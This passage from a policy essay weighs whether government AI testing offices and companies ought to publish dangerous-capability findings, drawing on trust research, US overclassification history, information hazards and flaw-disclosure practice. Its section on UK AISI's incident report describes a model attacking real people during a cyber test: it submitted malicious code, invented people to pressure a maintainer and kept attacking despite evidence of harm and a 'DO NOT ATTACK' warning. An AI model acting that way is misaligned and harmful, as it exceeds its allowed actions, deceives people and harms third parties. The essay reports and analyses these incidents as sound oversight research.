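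The effect also varies between people. *Transparency and Trust in Government* used an online experiment to test how it depended on prior knowledge and a general inclination to trust government. Among people who knew little about the subject, low transparency made the government seem less competent, whether or not they were inclined to trust it. High transparency made it seem better intentioned only to those inclined to distrust it. Most people know little about AI testing, so these results give some support to the claim that secrecy breeds suspicion, though the support is stronger for suspicion of incompetence than of bad motives.

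Openness may also affect whether officials deserve trust, by changing how they behave. Chen and Ganapati (2023), in *Do transparency mechanisms reduce government corruption?*, pooled studies of corruption and found that transparency reduced it by a small but significant amount. The effect was larger on subjective measures of corruption than on objective ones. An open office may therefore improve its reputation more than its conduct, so a rise in trust after publication would not by itself prove that its conduct had improved.

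### What the 2026 polls measured

Americans in 2026 were worried about AI and unimpressed by how politicians were handling it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but 67% disapproved of President Trump's performance on AI, and few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. In Quinnipiac University Poll's late September survey, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

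The polls don't show that people were objecting to secrecy, even though officials had stopped publishing CAISI's reports in June. A science teacher in Utah complained to the Associated Press about inaction, saying the government was letting companies do whatever they wanted. A government could publish every test result and still draw that complaint if it didn't act on the results.

Questions about trust are often too broad to be useful. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) asked Americans in November about the leaders of major AI companies as a group. O'Neill objects to such questions because people sensibly trust some bankers and not others, and trust the same banker with some things but not others. Someone might believe a company's published test scores but doubt its promise to delay a release. She prefers to look at what people do when they have a choice,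 but people can't choose a different national AI testing office.

### UK AISI's report on its own failed test

The best recent example of a testing body publishing something embarrassing is UK AISI's disclosure on 4 August 2026 that models it was testing had attacked real people and organisations on the internet. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cyber test across seven models. In ten runs, a model acted outside the test. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of resulting harm.

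The institute accepted much of the blame. Its staff had deliberately left internet access open and had not reconsidered that choice quickly enough as models improved. They had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran. In several runs they had also set up the task incorrectly, so that it appeared impossible to the model unless it went beyond the task's limits.

The detail lets readers correct the institute's more flattering statements. The institute stressed that it had contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it, but the same report dates the behaviour to 25 to 28 July, so it had gone on for up to three days before anyone noticed. A press release containing only the headline result would probably have mentioned the quick containment and omitted the delay in discovery.

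The disclosure is weaker evidence of candour than it first appears, because the story might well have come out anyway. The malicious code was on a public website, the maintainer had already challenged it, and the institute had to tell GitHub, the company that runs the site, so that what was left could be removed. OpenAI and Anthropic had also just reported incidents, which made it less humiliating for the institute to report its own.

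In October the institute's researchers published a follow-up on why the model had behaved this way, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). They recreated the situation in a simulation without internet access and added increasing evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run they observed, although when they asked it directly, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

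The follow-up publishes nearly everything except operational detail. The researchers gave their methods and numbers and printed excerpts of the model's reasoning, with placeholders for names and details of the test network. A few people at the institute and Anthropic could read the unredacted transcripts, and the institute was arranging access for METR to conduct an independent review. This mostly meets O'Neill's conditions, because readers know who made each claim and a qualified outsider can check it.

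Commentators reacted to the disclosure in different ways. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) began a blog post with "It happened again" and wrote that the institute had accidentally attacked other companies. Check Point's *Three AI security disclosures, fourteen days* praised the disclosure as a report that "most organizations would have quietly buried", though Check Point sells security products and benefits from such warnings. In the British civil service press, Dunton's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (2026) described the companies' models as having gone "rogue". By October the headlines were almost entirely about the model, as in Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026).

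A handful of articles can't show whether the public trusted the institute more or less after the disclosure. That would have required surveying people before and after, or randomly showing some people the report and others a vague statement.

The companies' behaviour offers a little more evidence. In September the institute reported on its blog that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. The December report on the Astra models shows that OpenAI kept working with the institute afterwards, so it evidently still thought the institute safe enough to deal with. Anthropic's refusals to submit new models in September are weak evidence about the effect of the July incident, because the White House had asked for American authorities to test first.

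### Panic and advertising

Alarming news about AI does not seem to have caused the panic that officials sometimes expect from alarming findings. Americans had heard a great deal of such news by the autumn of 2026, and 73% told Quinnipiac that they were concerned about a possible threat to human survival. Yet CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September that people wanted to slow AI development but not to stop it. General polls can't isolate the effect of any one finding, however, and the public might react differently to a sudden report that a model could help make a biological weapon.

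Overreaction in the press is a better-documented problem. The institute had asked readers to interpret the July incident "with caution and nuance", but Tech Times UK still headlined its 2026 article *AI Showed No Mercy*. Publishing the method didn't prevent that, but it did let outsiders point out that the October attacks took place in a simulation, which they couldn't have done if the institute had released only its most striking result.

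An opposing objection is that disclosure can advertise the model. A company that sells cyber tools may welcome a government announcement that its model is the best attacker yet tested, because customers will expect the same skill to be good for defence. UK AISI's finding that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its simulated network attack was a warning but also, unavoidably, a compliment. The institute has also described OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as one of the strongest models it had tested on cyber tasks, a description that could be used in marketing.

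The objection fits some findings much better than others. Few customers want a model that invents people to pressure a volunteer programmer. Companies also publish such findings about their own models. Anthropic, for example, has described its models' "recklessness" in cyber incidents, including one in which Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to the main public repository of Python software. A cynic could call even this a boast about how capable the model is, but it also harms the company, because customers also learn from it that the model may do serious damage while trying to finish a task.

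When a finding flatters the company, the caveats make it less useful as advertising. "First to complete the attack" sells better than "completed it in three of ten attempts, on a network with no active defenders". Companies will quote the first version whatever the testing office publishes, but a competitor or journalist can cite the second in response only if the office has published it.

The office can also limit the problem by deciding which models and tests it will report before it knows the results. If it published only Kestrel's successes, or only the strongest model's score, it would be promoting the company's product. Reporting every model's results on the same 20 attacks, including models that completed none, would give customers a fair comparison and leave the office less room to favor anyone. The company with the best result could still use it in advertising. That seems an acceptable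 drawback if hospitals learn what the model can do, leaving aside whether attackers would also learn which model to try.

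## What the study of overclassification found

Premise 4 of the case for publication is that companies and governments withhold more of their dangerous capability findings than safety requires. AI findings are too new and too few to provide much direct evidence. But since 1956, official commissions and researchers have studied the same question about American military and diplomatic secrets, and nearly all have concluded that the government keeps far too many. Their numbers support this conclusion less strongly than their confidence suggests, but their explanation of why governments overclassify is better, and much of it applies to AI.

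### How American classification works

The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which was still in force in August 2026, sets the rules for classifying government information. An official may classify information after determining that its unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe that damage. The information must also fall into one of eight broad categories, one of which, "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security", would cover many AI findings. The level depends on the expected damage: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage.

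Only 1,661 officials had the power to make these original decisions in fiscal year 2024, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). But anyone who repeats classified information in a new document must also mark that document, a step called derivative classification. Goitein told a Senate committee that more than four million people held security clearances (*Statement of Elizabeth Goitein*, 2023). In 2017, the last year with public figures, officials made just over 50,000 original decisions, and people with clearances made nearly 50 million derivative ones.

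The official who classifies something also sets a date for its release. The default is ten years and the usual maximum is 25. After 25 years, records of historical value are supposed to become public automatically unless an agency claims an exemption. In practice, several agencies review each document in turn. Goitein, of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, testified that reviewers often stop at the first exempt word, and the whole document generally stays secret until its next review at 50 years. Agencies released only about half of what they reviewed between 2010 and 2017.

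The order restrains officials quite well on paper. It forbids them to classify information to hide lawbreaking, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition, and requires them not to classify when they have significant doubt. But officials need only be able to describe the damage, not write the description down, and Goitein notes that nobody ordinarily reviews their decisions.

The government reported spending $10.17 billion on classification in fiscal year 2010, excluding the CIA, the NSA and other agencies whose classification spending was secret. Later figures are hard to use. Agencies reported spending $1.5 billion on clearance investigations in 2021, about $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024, but the oversight office could not tell whether the spending had changed or only the way agencies accounted for it.

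### Secrecy as a form of regulation

In 1997 a bipartisan commission under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan published the first study of government secrecy that Congress had authorised in 40 years. The Moynihan Commission's *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* describes secrecy as a form of regulation in which "the public cannot know the extent or the content of the regulation". Someone affected by a secret usually can't read it or complain about it, the way a factory owner can with a safety rule they think is excessive.

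The comparison helps explain how secrecy can grow without anyone acting in bad faith. An agency that classifies a document benefits from whatever protection secrecy provides, while the harms fall mostly on people outside it, such as researchers, voters and other agencies. The commission complained that officials based the initial decision to classify solely on damage to national security. It proposed a law that would require them to weigh the benefit of disclosure too, and would end secrecy after ten years unless an agency certified that it was still necessary.

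Under the current order, a senior official may release properly classified information when the public interest outweighs the damage, but this is an exception meant to be rare, and nobody has a right to demand it in court. An official deciding whether to classify Kestrel's score would not normally have to consider how hospitals could use it.

The commission accepted that the government must keep some secrets, including the identities of sources whose lives would be at risk and information that could aid terrorists. A working exploit would clearly belong on that list. The commission also argued that the government could protect its important secrets better if it kept fewer. People who handle trivial secrets all day stop taking the markings seriously, and needless secrets force agencies to give more people clearances. If a testing office put the same marking on Kestrel's threshold, its score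 and its seven attack records, the staff might treat the attack records as casually as the threshold.

### Where the 50 and 90 per cent come from

Writers on secrecy often say that 50% to 90% of classified information doesn't need protection. Goitein and Shapiro (2011) collected the best-known estimates in *Reducing Overclassification Through Accountability*, and Goitein repeated them to the Senate. Thomas Blanton (2016) included a much lower figure in his testimony. He is director of the National Security Archive, a private group that campaigns for the release of government records.

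| Who made the estimate | Share that was unnecessary | How they reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Rodney McDaniel, executive secretary of President Reagan's National Security Council | 90% | Judgement from experience in office |
| A Defense Science Board task force under Frederick Seitz, 1970 | "Perhaps as much as 90 percent" of classified scientific and technical information | Judgement of an expert panel |
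| Carol Haave, a deputy under secretary of defense, 2004 | 50% | Testimony to a House subcommittee |
| Senator John Kerry, 1993 | All but a hundred or two hundred pages of thousands of documents | Recollection of documents his committee had reviewed |
| Administrators of the classification system, to the Moynihan Commission | 5% to 10% | Testimony about their own system |

Goitein describes no sample or count behind the first three estimates. McDaniel also said that protecting bureaucratic turf accounted for as much as 90% of classification. That looks like the same judgement stated in reverse, so it shouldn't count as separate evidence.

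The Seitz estimate is the most relevant to AI because it concerns science and technology, but the words "perhaps as much as" make it an upper limit. Kerry at least was referring to particular documents, from an inquiry into prisoners of war and missing soldiers. But according to the Moynihan Commission, he was judging whether they had any "current" importance. A document that deserved secrecy during a war may no longer deserve it 20 years later.

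Critics who call these estimates impressions are therefore right. The government could have replaced them with a measurement. In 1994 another official commission proposed that each agency appoint an ombudsman to review a representative sample of its classified documents and identify who was making mistakes, but agencies never did this. The oversight office's own inspections don't measure overclassification. In 2024 it checked 161 classified documents and found errors or discrepancies in 34% of them, but these were mostly faults such as a missing list of sources, which don't show whether a document needed to be secret.

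However, Premise 4 doesn't depend on the 90% figure. The lowest estimate came from people with an interest in defending the system, and even 5% of 50 million classification decisions a year would be 2.5 million needless ones. The estimates can't be used to work out the odds that a particular AI finding is safe to publish.

### What the appeals panel released

Better evidence comes from cases where someone re-examined the documents. Anyone can ask an agency to review a particular classified document. A dissatisfied requester can appeal within the agency and then to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP), whose members represent the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives, the director of national intelligence and the national security adviser. Only the president can overrule the panel.

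Agencies often release at least part of what is requested the first time they are asked. Goitein and Shapiro report that between 1996 and 2010, agencies kept only 8% of the pages entirely secret on initial review. The appeals panel, ISCAP, then released much of what the agencies had still refused. The figures below come from the Federation of American Scientists' *ISCAP to Provide Increased Disclosure of Its Decisions*, a presentation by ISCAP (2019) and the oversight office's report for 2024.

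| Period | Documents | Released in full | Released in part | Secrecy upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running total from May 1996 | 1,195 | 24% | 40% | 36% |
| Fiscal year 2018 | 145 | 38% | 39% | 23% |
| Fiscal year 2019 | 88 | 25% | 28% | 47% |
| Fiscal year 2024 | 33 | 61% | 18% | 21% |

The panel's members are senior officials from the agencies that keep the secrets, not campaigners for disclosure. The Federation of American Scientists points out that each release in effect overruled one of the panel's own member agencies. By contrast, Goitein and Shapiro found that judges almost never overturn classification decisions in FOIA cases, so a lawsuit over a classified AI framework is unlikely to succeed.

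These percentages don't measure how much of all classified information is unnecessary, because requesters choose documents they want and expect to get. LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) adds that a small group of requesters files most of the appeals. Many of the documents are also very old. The 2024 decisions included papers on American involvement in Laos in 1961, and releasing them now doesn't show that anyone was wrong to classify them then.

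The share released in full also depends on whether one counts documents or pages. In 2024 the panel released 61% of the documents in full, but these were short and contained only 32% of the pages. Most of the pages were in six long documents that the panel released in part.

Formal challenges to classification from inside the government give critics of secrecy less support. People with clearances brought 722 challenges in fiscal year 2010, and only 16% succeeded even partly. These cases less often concern historical documents, so they may be a better guide to a recent AI finding. However, some challengers were arguing for more secrecy, and all had to put their names to a complaint about a colleague's decision.

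The partial releases are probably the most useful result for AI. In the running total they outnumber both the full releases and the refusals. Agencies had often withheld a whole document when only part of it was secret. Publishing AI findings without the operational detail would be the same kind of partial release, and it should be easier to separate Kestrel's scores from its attack records than to separate a spy's report from the clues to who wrote it.

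But this kind of review is too slow for AI. The panel had more than 1,200 appeals waiting in August 2026, over half of them because an agency had missed a deadline, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). That month the panel released 38 documents in a case whose number dates it to 2008, and at that pace Kestrel's successors would be obsolete before anyone ruled on Kestrel.

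### A model of the official's choice

Goitein lists seven motives for needless secrecy. Agencies have a culture of secrecy left over from the Cold War. Busy officials classify by habit because it is quicker, and cautious ones do it to be safe. Classifying a document makes it and its author look important. Secrecy also lets officials exclude rival agencies, act without critics involved, and hide misconduct. Officials can also suffer severely for revealing too much but hardly at all for revealing too little.

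A small model shows how much that last imbalance can explain by itself. Let p be the chance that releasing some information leads to harm, H the size of the harm, and V the value of the release to everyone who would use the information. Society should withhold the information when

p × H > V.

The official makes a different comparison. Let B be what the official would personally lose if a release led to harm, and S what the official would personally lose by keeping a needless secret. An official who considers only these costs will withhold when

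p × B > S.

The value to the public has disappeared, because other people receive it, and S is close to zero. Since 1978, executive orders have allowed agencies to dismiss people for wilful overclassification, but Goitein found no sign that anyone had ever lost a job or the authority to classify for it.

Suppose an official is deciding whether to publish Kestrel's score of seven out of 20 and the test method. Publication has a one in 1,000 chance of leading someone to carry out an attack that does $50 million of damage, so the expected harm is $50,000. Hospitals and other organisations would gain $2 million from knowing what to defend against, so society should want the score published. But if an attack followed, the official would lose a career worth $1 million, which makes the expected personal cost of publishing $1,000. Secrecy costs the official perhaps $10 in time spent answering complaints,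 so the official withholds the score.

With these invented numbers, society gains from publication whenever the chance of harm is below 4%, but the official will publish only if it is below one in 100,000. Withholding anything between those two figures is overclassification, and even an honest official would do it.

Now suppose the document is a complete laboratory protocol for making a dangerous virus, which a model wrote during a test. The chance of harm is still one in 1,000, but the harm is a pandemic that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm is therefore $1 billion, far more than the $2 million the release is worth to researchers. The official still compares $1,000 with $10 and withholds the protocol, which is the right decision in this case.

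Because the official behaves the same way in both cases, outsiders can learn almost nothing from a refusal about which kind of document they are asking for. Officials' bad incentives also don't prove that a particular secret is unnecessary, so someone has to examine the document to find out.

The model implies that the incentives that produce too much secrecy about ordinary findings can produce too little about the worst ones, because an official can lose only one career, however many people die. If the chance of harm from the virus protocol were one in 200,000, the expected harm would be $5 million and society should still withhold it. But the official's expected loss would be only $5, so self-interest would favor publishing, though conscience would probably stop most people. Companies have a similar problem, because a firm can't lose more than everything it owns.

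Goitein and Shapiro proposed reforms that would give officials more reason to avoid needless secrecy and less reason to fear leaving information unclassified. Officials would explain each classification on a short electronic form, and inspectors general would audit a selection of decisions, with escalating consequences for repeat offenders. People who successfully challenged a classification would get a small cash award. People who left information unclassified because the guidance was unclear would not be punished.

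Auditors would have to distinguish justified secrets from unjustified ones. If officials had to pay $5,000 for withholding anything, the official in the example would publish the virus protocol as well as Kestrel's score.

### Embarrassment and turf

Some secrets protect officials even when release would harm nobody else. The model so far covers only information that officials withhold because they fear it could do harm. Goitein and Shapiro describe how the FBI wiretapped Martin Luther King Jr. in the 1960s to discredit him, and marked the information Top Secret. An FBI official warned that the attorney general might reprimand King over the material, which would make it hard to collect more. The bureau's director, J. Edgar Hoover, decided not to give the attorney general a copy.

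Rivalry between agencies also leads to overclassification. Former intelligence officers told *The Washington Post* that the CIA had raised the classification of some of its most sensitive information to keep it from staff at the National Counterterrorism Center, which is part of a rival office.

Officials can also release only the parts of a document that support their case. In the 1980s, when the Reagan administration wanted Congress to approve military aid to El Salvador, it released parts of a CIA report that said Salvadoran officers had promised to punish human rights offenders. It withheld the report's conclusion that the Salvadoran government was incapable of a real crackdown on death squads. The release gave readers more information but probably left them with a less accurate view than they had before.

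In the model, motives like these add a personal disadvantage to release, which remains even when p is zero. They are harder to correct than excessive caution, because better evidence that a document is harmless won't change the decision of someone who never thought it was dangerous.

### What carries over to government AI testing

An official who publishes a finding shortly before an attack can expect to be blamed for the attack, whether or not the attacker had read the finding. If the official withholds the finding and a hospital fails to prepare as a result, nobody will trace that failure to the unpublished report. This imbalance is probably at least as strong for AI as for older secrets, because few officials can confidently judge what an attacker could learn from a capability score.

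Fear of embarrassment is another motive for overclassification that could also affect AI testing. Suppose a testing office clears Kestrel for general release on a score of four, and a better-run test later gives nine. Customers would most need the second score, but the office would least like to publish it. UK AISI's report on its own failed test shows that an office can resist this temptation, though much of what happened might have become public anyway.

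Rivalry between agencies is harder to demonstrate as a reason for overclassification. Several American agencies now have a stake in AI testing, and one that controls classified results can decide which of the others see them and can therefore dispute its conclusions. That gives agencies a motive to overclassify but doesn't show that any of them has acted on it.

Derivative classification could spread AI secrecy further than anyone intended. Executive Order 14409, the 2026 order on AI, set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. A memo that quotes a classified threshold from that process must also be marked classified, and so must an email that quotes the memo. The classified parts could be small, but hurried staff might mark the whole document, and a reviewer might later stop reading at the first classified sentence.

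The volume of records, a familiar excuse for overclassification, is a much weaker excuse for withholding dangerous capability findings. Goitein cites an estimate that a single intelligence agency would need two million employees to manually review the records it accumulates in a year. Dangerous capability findings are few enough that someone could read them all and mark the passages that need protection.

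### Companies as keepers of secrets

Most findings about dangerous AI capabilities belong to companies, and the research on classification applies less well to them. The White House order covers only information that the government owns, controls or has had produced for it, so it normally doesn't cover a company's test of its own model. The company can keep the result secret without a national security reason, a release date or review by an appeals panel. The order also doesn't stop it from hiding a result to avoid embarrassment.

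The order also forbids officials to use secrecy to restrain competition, whereas companies keep trade secrets to stay ahead of competitors. A company that withholds a test method for that reason may have the right to do so, but it is withholding more than safety requires, which is the whole of premise 4.

Companies have reasons to publish that officials lack. Customers want to know what they are buying, researchers prefer to work for firms that publish, and a company that says nothing risks being regulated. Needless secrecy therefore harms a company more than it harms an official. This may be why OpenAI and Anthropic publish long reports on their models while the American government has withheld seven pages of testing rules.

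Companies have reasons both to disclose and to withhold, so their secrecy is more likely to be selective than total. That makes the El Salvador report a closer parallel than the millions of routine classification decisions. A company can publish 180 pages and leave out the five that would change a reader's mind. Evidence that premise 4 holds for companies has to come from comparing public reports with private ones, as METR has done for Anthropic, but few such comparisons exist so far.

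### Results that age quickly and harms that don't

A default secrecy period of ten years makes little sense for an AI model's test score, which people need while the model is in use, though it may suit a war plan. Suppose that publishing Kestrel's score is worth $2 million on the day of the model's release, and that the value halves every three months. Publication would be worth $125,000 after a year, less than $8,000 after two years, and almost nothing after ten.

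Fast ageing also weakens the case for secrecy, because many of the dangers fade. Once maintainers have fixed a flaw and most users have installed the fix, an account of how Kestrel exploited it helps attackers much less. The Moynihan Commission thought officials should consider each secret's life cycle, since some need protection for a day and others for a generation. For most cyber findings, the right period is probably months.

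A method for making a pathogen more dangerous could stay useful to an attacker for decades. The classification system already has an exception of this kind. Agencies may generally keep only two sorts of information secret beyond 50 years, the identities of human sources and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction.

The well-known examples of overclassification include a Navy report on shark attacks, a diplomat's description of a wedding in Dagestan, and the fact that General Pinochet of Chile drank pisco sours. They show that officials classify harmless information, but they are little evidence of how often officials are wrong about virus protocols.

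Even when most secret findings are overclassified, publishing all of them can do more harm than good. Suppose that 90 of 100 secret findings are harmless and that publishing each would be worth $10,000, while publishing each of the other ten would cause $1 million of expected harm. McDaniel's 90% would be exactly right, but publishing all 100 would gain $900,000 and lose $10 million. The sensible response to such a rate is to sort the findings, at least roughly, before publishing them.

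### The advantage of hindsight

Defenders of classification can fairly object that critics judge old secrets with hindsight. An official in 1961 did not know which details about Laos would matter, and a document that is harmless when released in 2024 might have done harm in 1961. Successful secrecy also leaves little evidence, because nobody can point to an attack that withholding a document prevented.

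In some of the best cases, however, anyone could have seen at the time that secrecy was pointless. The Navy's shark report, for example, included an article that the *Brooklyn Museum Quarterly* had published in 1916, and newspapers had already covered at least five of the attacks.

In 1971 the government asked the Supreme Court to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam. Before the hearing, Solicitor General Erwin Griswold, who had to argue the government's side, reviewed the items that the agencies wanted to protect and concluded that most posed no serious threat. He pressed only a fraction of the claims in court. Griswold described this in 1989 and may have remembered his judgement as better than it was, but the government did narrow its case before anyone knew what effect publication would have.

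The hindsight objection is stronger for AI. Evaluators have only a few years' experience of what attackers do with published scores, and models are changing quickly. If no attack has yet followed from a published score, that is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence about the next, more capable model. An office that withholds a finding could reduce the problem by recording its reasons, including what harm it expects and by when. Reviewers could then check the prediction against events instead of guessing what officials had feared.

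### Combining harmless pieces

Officials sometimes withhold individually harmless facts because someone could combine them. The 2009 order lets officials classify a collection of unclassified items for this reason, but only if together the items reveal an additional connection that meets the standard for classification and that the individual items don't already reveal.

Separate disclosures about AI findings can be dangerous in combination. Suppose one report says that Kestrel succeeded in every attack on software for transferring patient records. A second gives the date the test ended, and a third says that an unnamed supplier to hospitals will issue an urgent repair next month. Each report alone would not help an attacker much, but together they suggest which product to examine and how long its users will remain exposed. AI models that can search and compare thousands of documents make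 such combinations easier to find than they were in 2009.

Without limits, however, the argument would justify hiding anything, since any fact might reveal something when combined with others. The order's wording helps limit it. An official who relies on it should be able to tell an independent reviewer which pieces combine, what they reveal and why that would do damage. In the Kestrel example, the office could wait to name the type of software until the repair was out and still publish the score of seven, the number of attempts and the state of the safeguards.

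Defenders also need to combine pieces of information. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA did not tell the FBI that one future hijacker had entered the United States and that another had obtained an American visa. The 9/11 Commission concluded that such failures made the plot harder to detect, and blamed them partly on overclassification. Similarly, a hospital that knows its own network might recognise a danger in Kestrel's results that the testing office missed, but only if it can see the results.

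## Which parts of a finding would help an attacker

An attacker can read the same published report as the hospital. Premise 5 of the case for publication, that publication does less harm than good, therefore depends on what new information an attacker could get from each layer of a finding.

Opponents of publication argue that attackers can use much more than a working exploit. A headline can reveal which model is worth stealing, a table of scores can show which kinds of attack succeed, and an account of the test can show how to get more out of the model. Defenders have to protect every system because an attacker needs only one weak one. An office that publishes too much can't take the information back.

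### Data, ideas and attention

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, while an idea hazard comes from a general idea that a well-prepared person could develop without them. Even showing that something is possible can create an idea hazard, because imitators then know that their effort could succeed.

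An attention hazard is the risk that drawing attention to already public information will do harm. Bostrom argues that there are countless ways to hurt people, and that an adversary has to search through them for a good one. Officials who keep discussing the danger they fear most can shorten that search.

These hazards roughly match the layers of a finding. The records of Kestrel's seven successful attacks are a data hazard, since someone could reuse them. The scores and method are mainly an idea hazard, because they show that a model can break into a certain kind of network and roughly how much computing time it needs. The headline conveys the same idea less precisely, and it also creates an attention hazard by naming Kestrel. The rules and the decision create little besides an attention hazard, since a thief who hears that only vetted firms may use Kestrel's cyber functions could infer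 that those functions are worth stealing.

The headline helps attackers less if they would have guessed well without it. Suppose someone wants a model's help with a cyberattack, only one of 20 models is good enough, and trying each takes a week. Trying them in random order would take 10.5 weeks on average, so a headline naming the right model would save 9.5 weeks. But most attackers would start with the models best known for programming. If there are three of these and the right one is among them, the search would take two weeks on average and the headline would save only one.

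A headline result helps an attacker most when it is surprising, such as when a cheap, obscure model does well. But defenders also learn the most from surprising results.

Withholding a result can also draw attention to it. Bostrom cites *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. If a testing office normally published its headlines within a week and said nothing about Kestrel for two months, attackers would probably guess why. Delaying every result by the same amount of time would reveal less than delaying only the alarming ones.

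### Al-Zawahiri's letter

The best-known evidence for attention hazards is a letter of 15 April 1999 from Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, to al-Qaeda's military commander, Mohammed Atef. After the fall of the Taliban, *The Wall Street Journal* recovered the computer that held the letter. Al-Zawahiri, who had been reading a book about chemical and biological weapons, wrote that al-Qaeda had become aware of them only when "the enemy drew our attention to them by repeatedly expressing concerns" about how easily people could make them. The next month the two men started a small weapons programme with a budget of a few thousand dollars.

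The people who issued those warnings revealed no secrets and presumably wanted to prevent an attack. But their claim that the weapons were easy to make impressed al-Zawahiri. Announcing that novices can write a feasible virus protocol with Kestrel's help would make much the same claim, even with every laboratory step removed.

The letter is good evidence that attention hazards are real, but one case can't show how common they are. Nobody has a comparable record of the people who heard the same warnings and did nothing, or of the attacks that became harder because governments acted on them. Al-Zawahiri was also trying to persuade a colleague, and he may have simplified how the group's interest began.

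The programme has other possible explanations. The Jamestown Foundation, a research institute, suggests that al-Qaeda may have turned to biology because its nuclear effort had stalled, to its frustration, or because it wanted biological weapons for what they could do. Bin Laden had called acquiring weapons of mass destruction a religious duty, so Western warnings may have redirected an existing ambition. Some of his followers may have had biological weapons before the letter. Sharaf-al-Din (1999) reported this on 6 March in *Bin-Ladin Men Reportedly Possess Biological Weapons*, but relied on defendants' confessions in an Egyptian military case, which are weak evidence.

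By 2026 officials and companies had been warning for years that AI might help people make biological weapons, so one more report probably adds little to the attention that danger already gets. The letter is more worrying as a precedent for findings about dangers that hardly anyone has discussed. If evaluators discovered that Kestrel was unexpectedly good at some neglected way of doing harm, publishing even one sentence saying so could draw attackers' attention to it, as the Western warnings apparently drew al-Zawahiri's attention to biological weapons.

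### What the attacker already has

Uplift depends on what an attacker already has, and a finding can provide much less uplift than the model it describes. Suppose a trial shows that novices succeed at a dangerous task 2% of the time alone and 20% of the time with a model called Kestrel. Using Kestrel gives them 18 percentage points of uplift. Reading the result gives them only a reason to look for Kestrel, which they may not be able to get.

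Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out what determines the uplift from a publication. Attackers gain nothing from information they would have obtained anyway, by discovering it themselves or getting it from one another, which the paper calls counterfactual possession. They also gain nothing from information they can't understand or apply. Let q be the chance that an attacker would have got the information anyway, and a the chance that the attacker can use it. If these chances are independent, publication raises the chance that the attacker has usable information by

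(1 − q) × a.

With invented numbers for a published test method, the result might be:

| Attacker | Would have it anyway (q) | Can use it (a) | Added by publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Trained criminal group | 20% | 50% | 40% |
| State intelligence agency | 95% | 90% | 4.5% |

Shevlane and Dafoe call the middle of this range the "Goldilocks zone", where attackers are skilled enough to apply the information but not to discover it. Disclosure is therefore still a risk when a hostile state already knows the method, because a criminal group in this zone doesn't, and there may be many such groups.

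The added risk depends on which part of a finding is published. A working exploit may need almost no skill to run, so publishing one might raise a novice's chance of using it to 60%, and the added risk would rise from 1% to 60%. This is the main reason to treat operational detail differently from scores, since an attacker can't use a score such as "seven out of 20" to break into a hospital.

The uplift shrinks as the information becomes more widely known. If 90% of criminal groups already had the method, publication would add only 5 percentage points for them instead of 40. Attackers also gain less from an official report on a model that anyone can download, because they can test it themselves, though the report may still save them time. Under the withhold-or-release rule from the research on overclassification, the office counts only the harm that publication adds, because the rest would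 happen even if it withheld the finding.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument that a company does no harm by publishing something a rival will soon publish anyway. If ten companies all reason this way, all ten can publish something dangerous while each blames the other nine. They think researchers should ask what they would want the whole field to do. This seems right for information that would spread only because researchers kept publishing it, but it is no reason to hide what attackers can easily find for themselves.

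Test methods raise a harder problem. Evaluators and attackers both want to get everything they can out of a model, so knowledge gathered for defence can also be useful for attack. UK AISI's report that Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at its largest computing budget could encourage an attacker to use more computing power, though that is a fairly obvious step. The exact steps testers used to get round Kestrel's safeguards would be much more useful to an attacker, which is why they count as operational detail.

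### How software researchers disclose flaws

People who find flaws in software have argued for decades about publishing them, and most of their practices fall between secrecy and complete openness. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything at once. Users can then protect themselves if they know how, and the software's maintainers come under pressure to act. But attackers also get the details before the maintainers have written a fix for users to install.

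Coordinated disclosure is meant to reverse that order. The finder reports the flaw privately, the maintainers write and test a patch, and everyone who knows about the flaw agrees to keep it secret until a set date. The maintainers then release the patch with a description of the flaw. Finders often hold back a working exploit for longer, so users have time to install the patch.

A deadline is necessary because maintainers can otherwise leave a flaw unfixed indefinitely. If the finder will publish after, say, 90 days whether or not the flaw is fixed, the maintainers have a reason to hurry. But publishing before a patch exists exposes users, so finders sometimes extend the deadline when maintainers are making progress.

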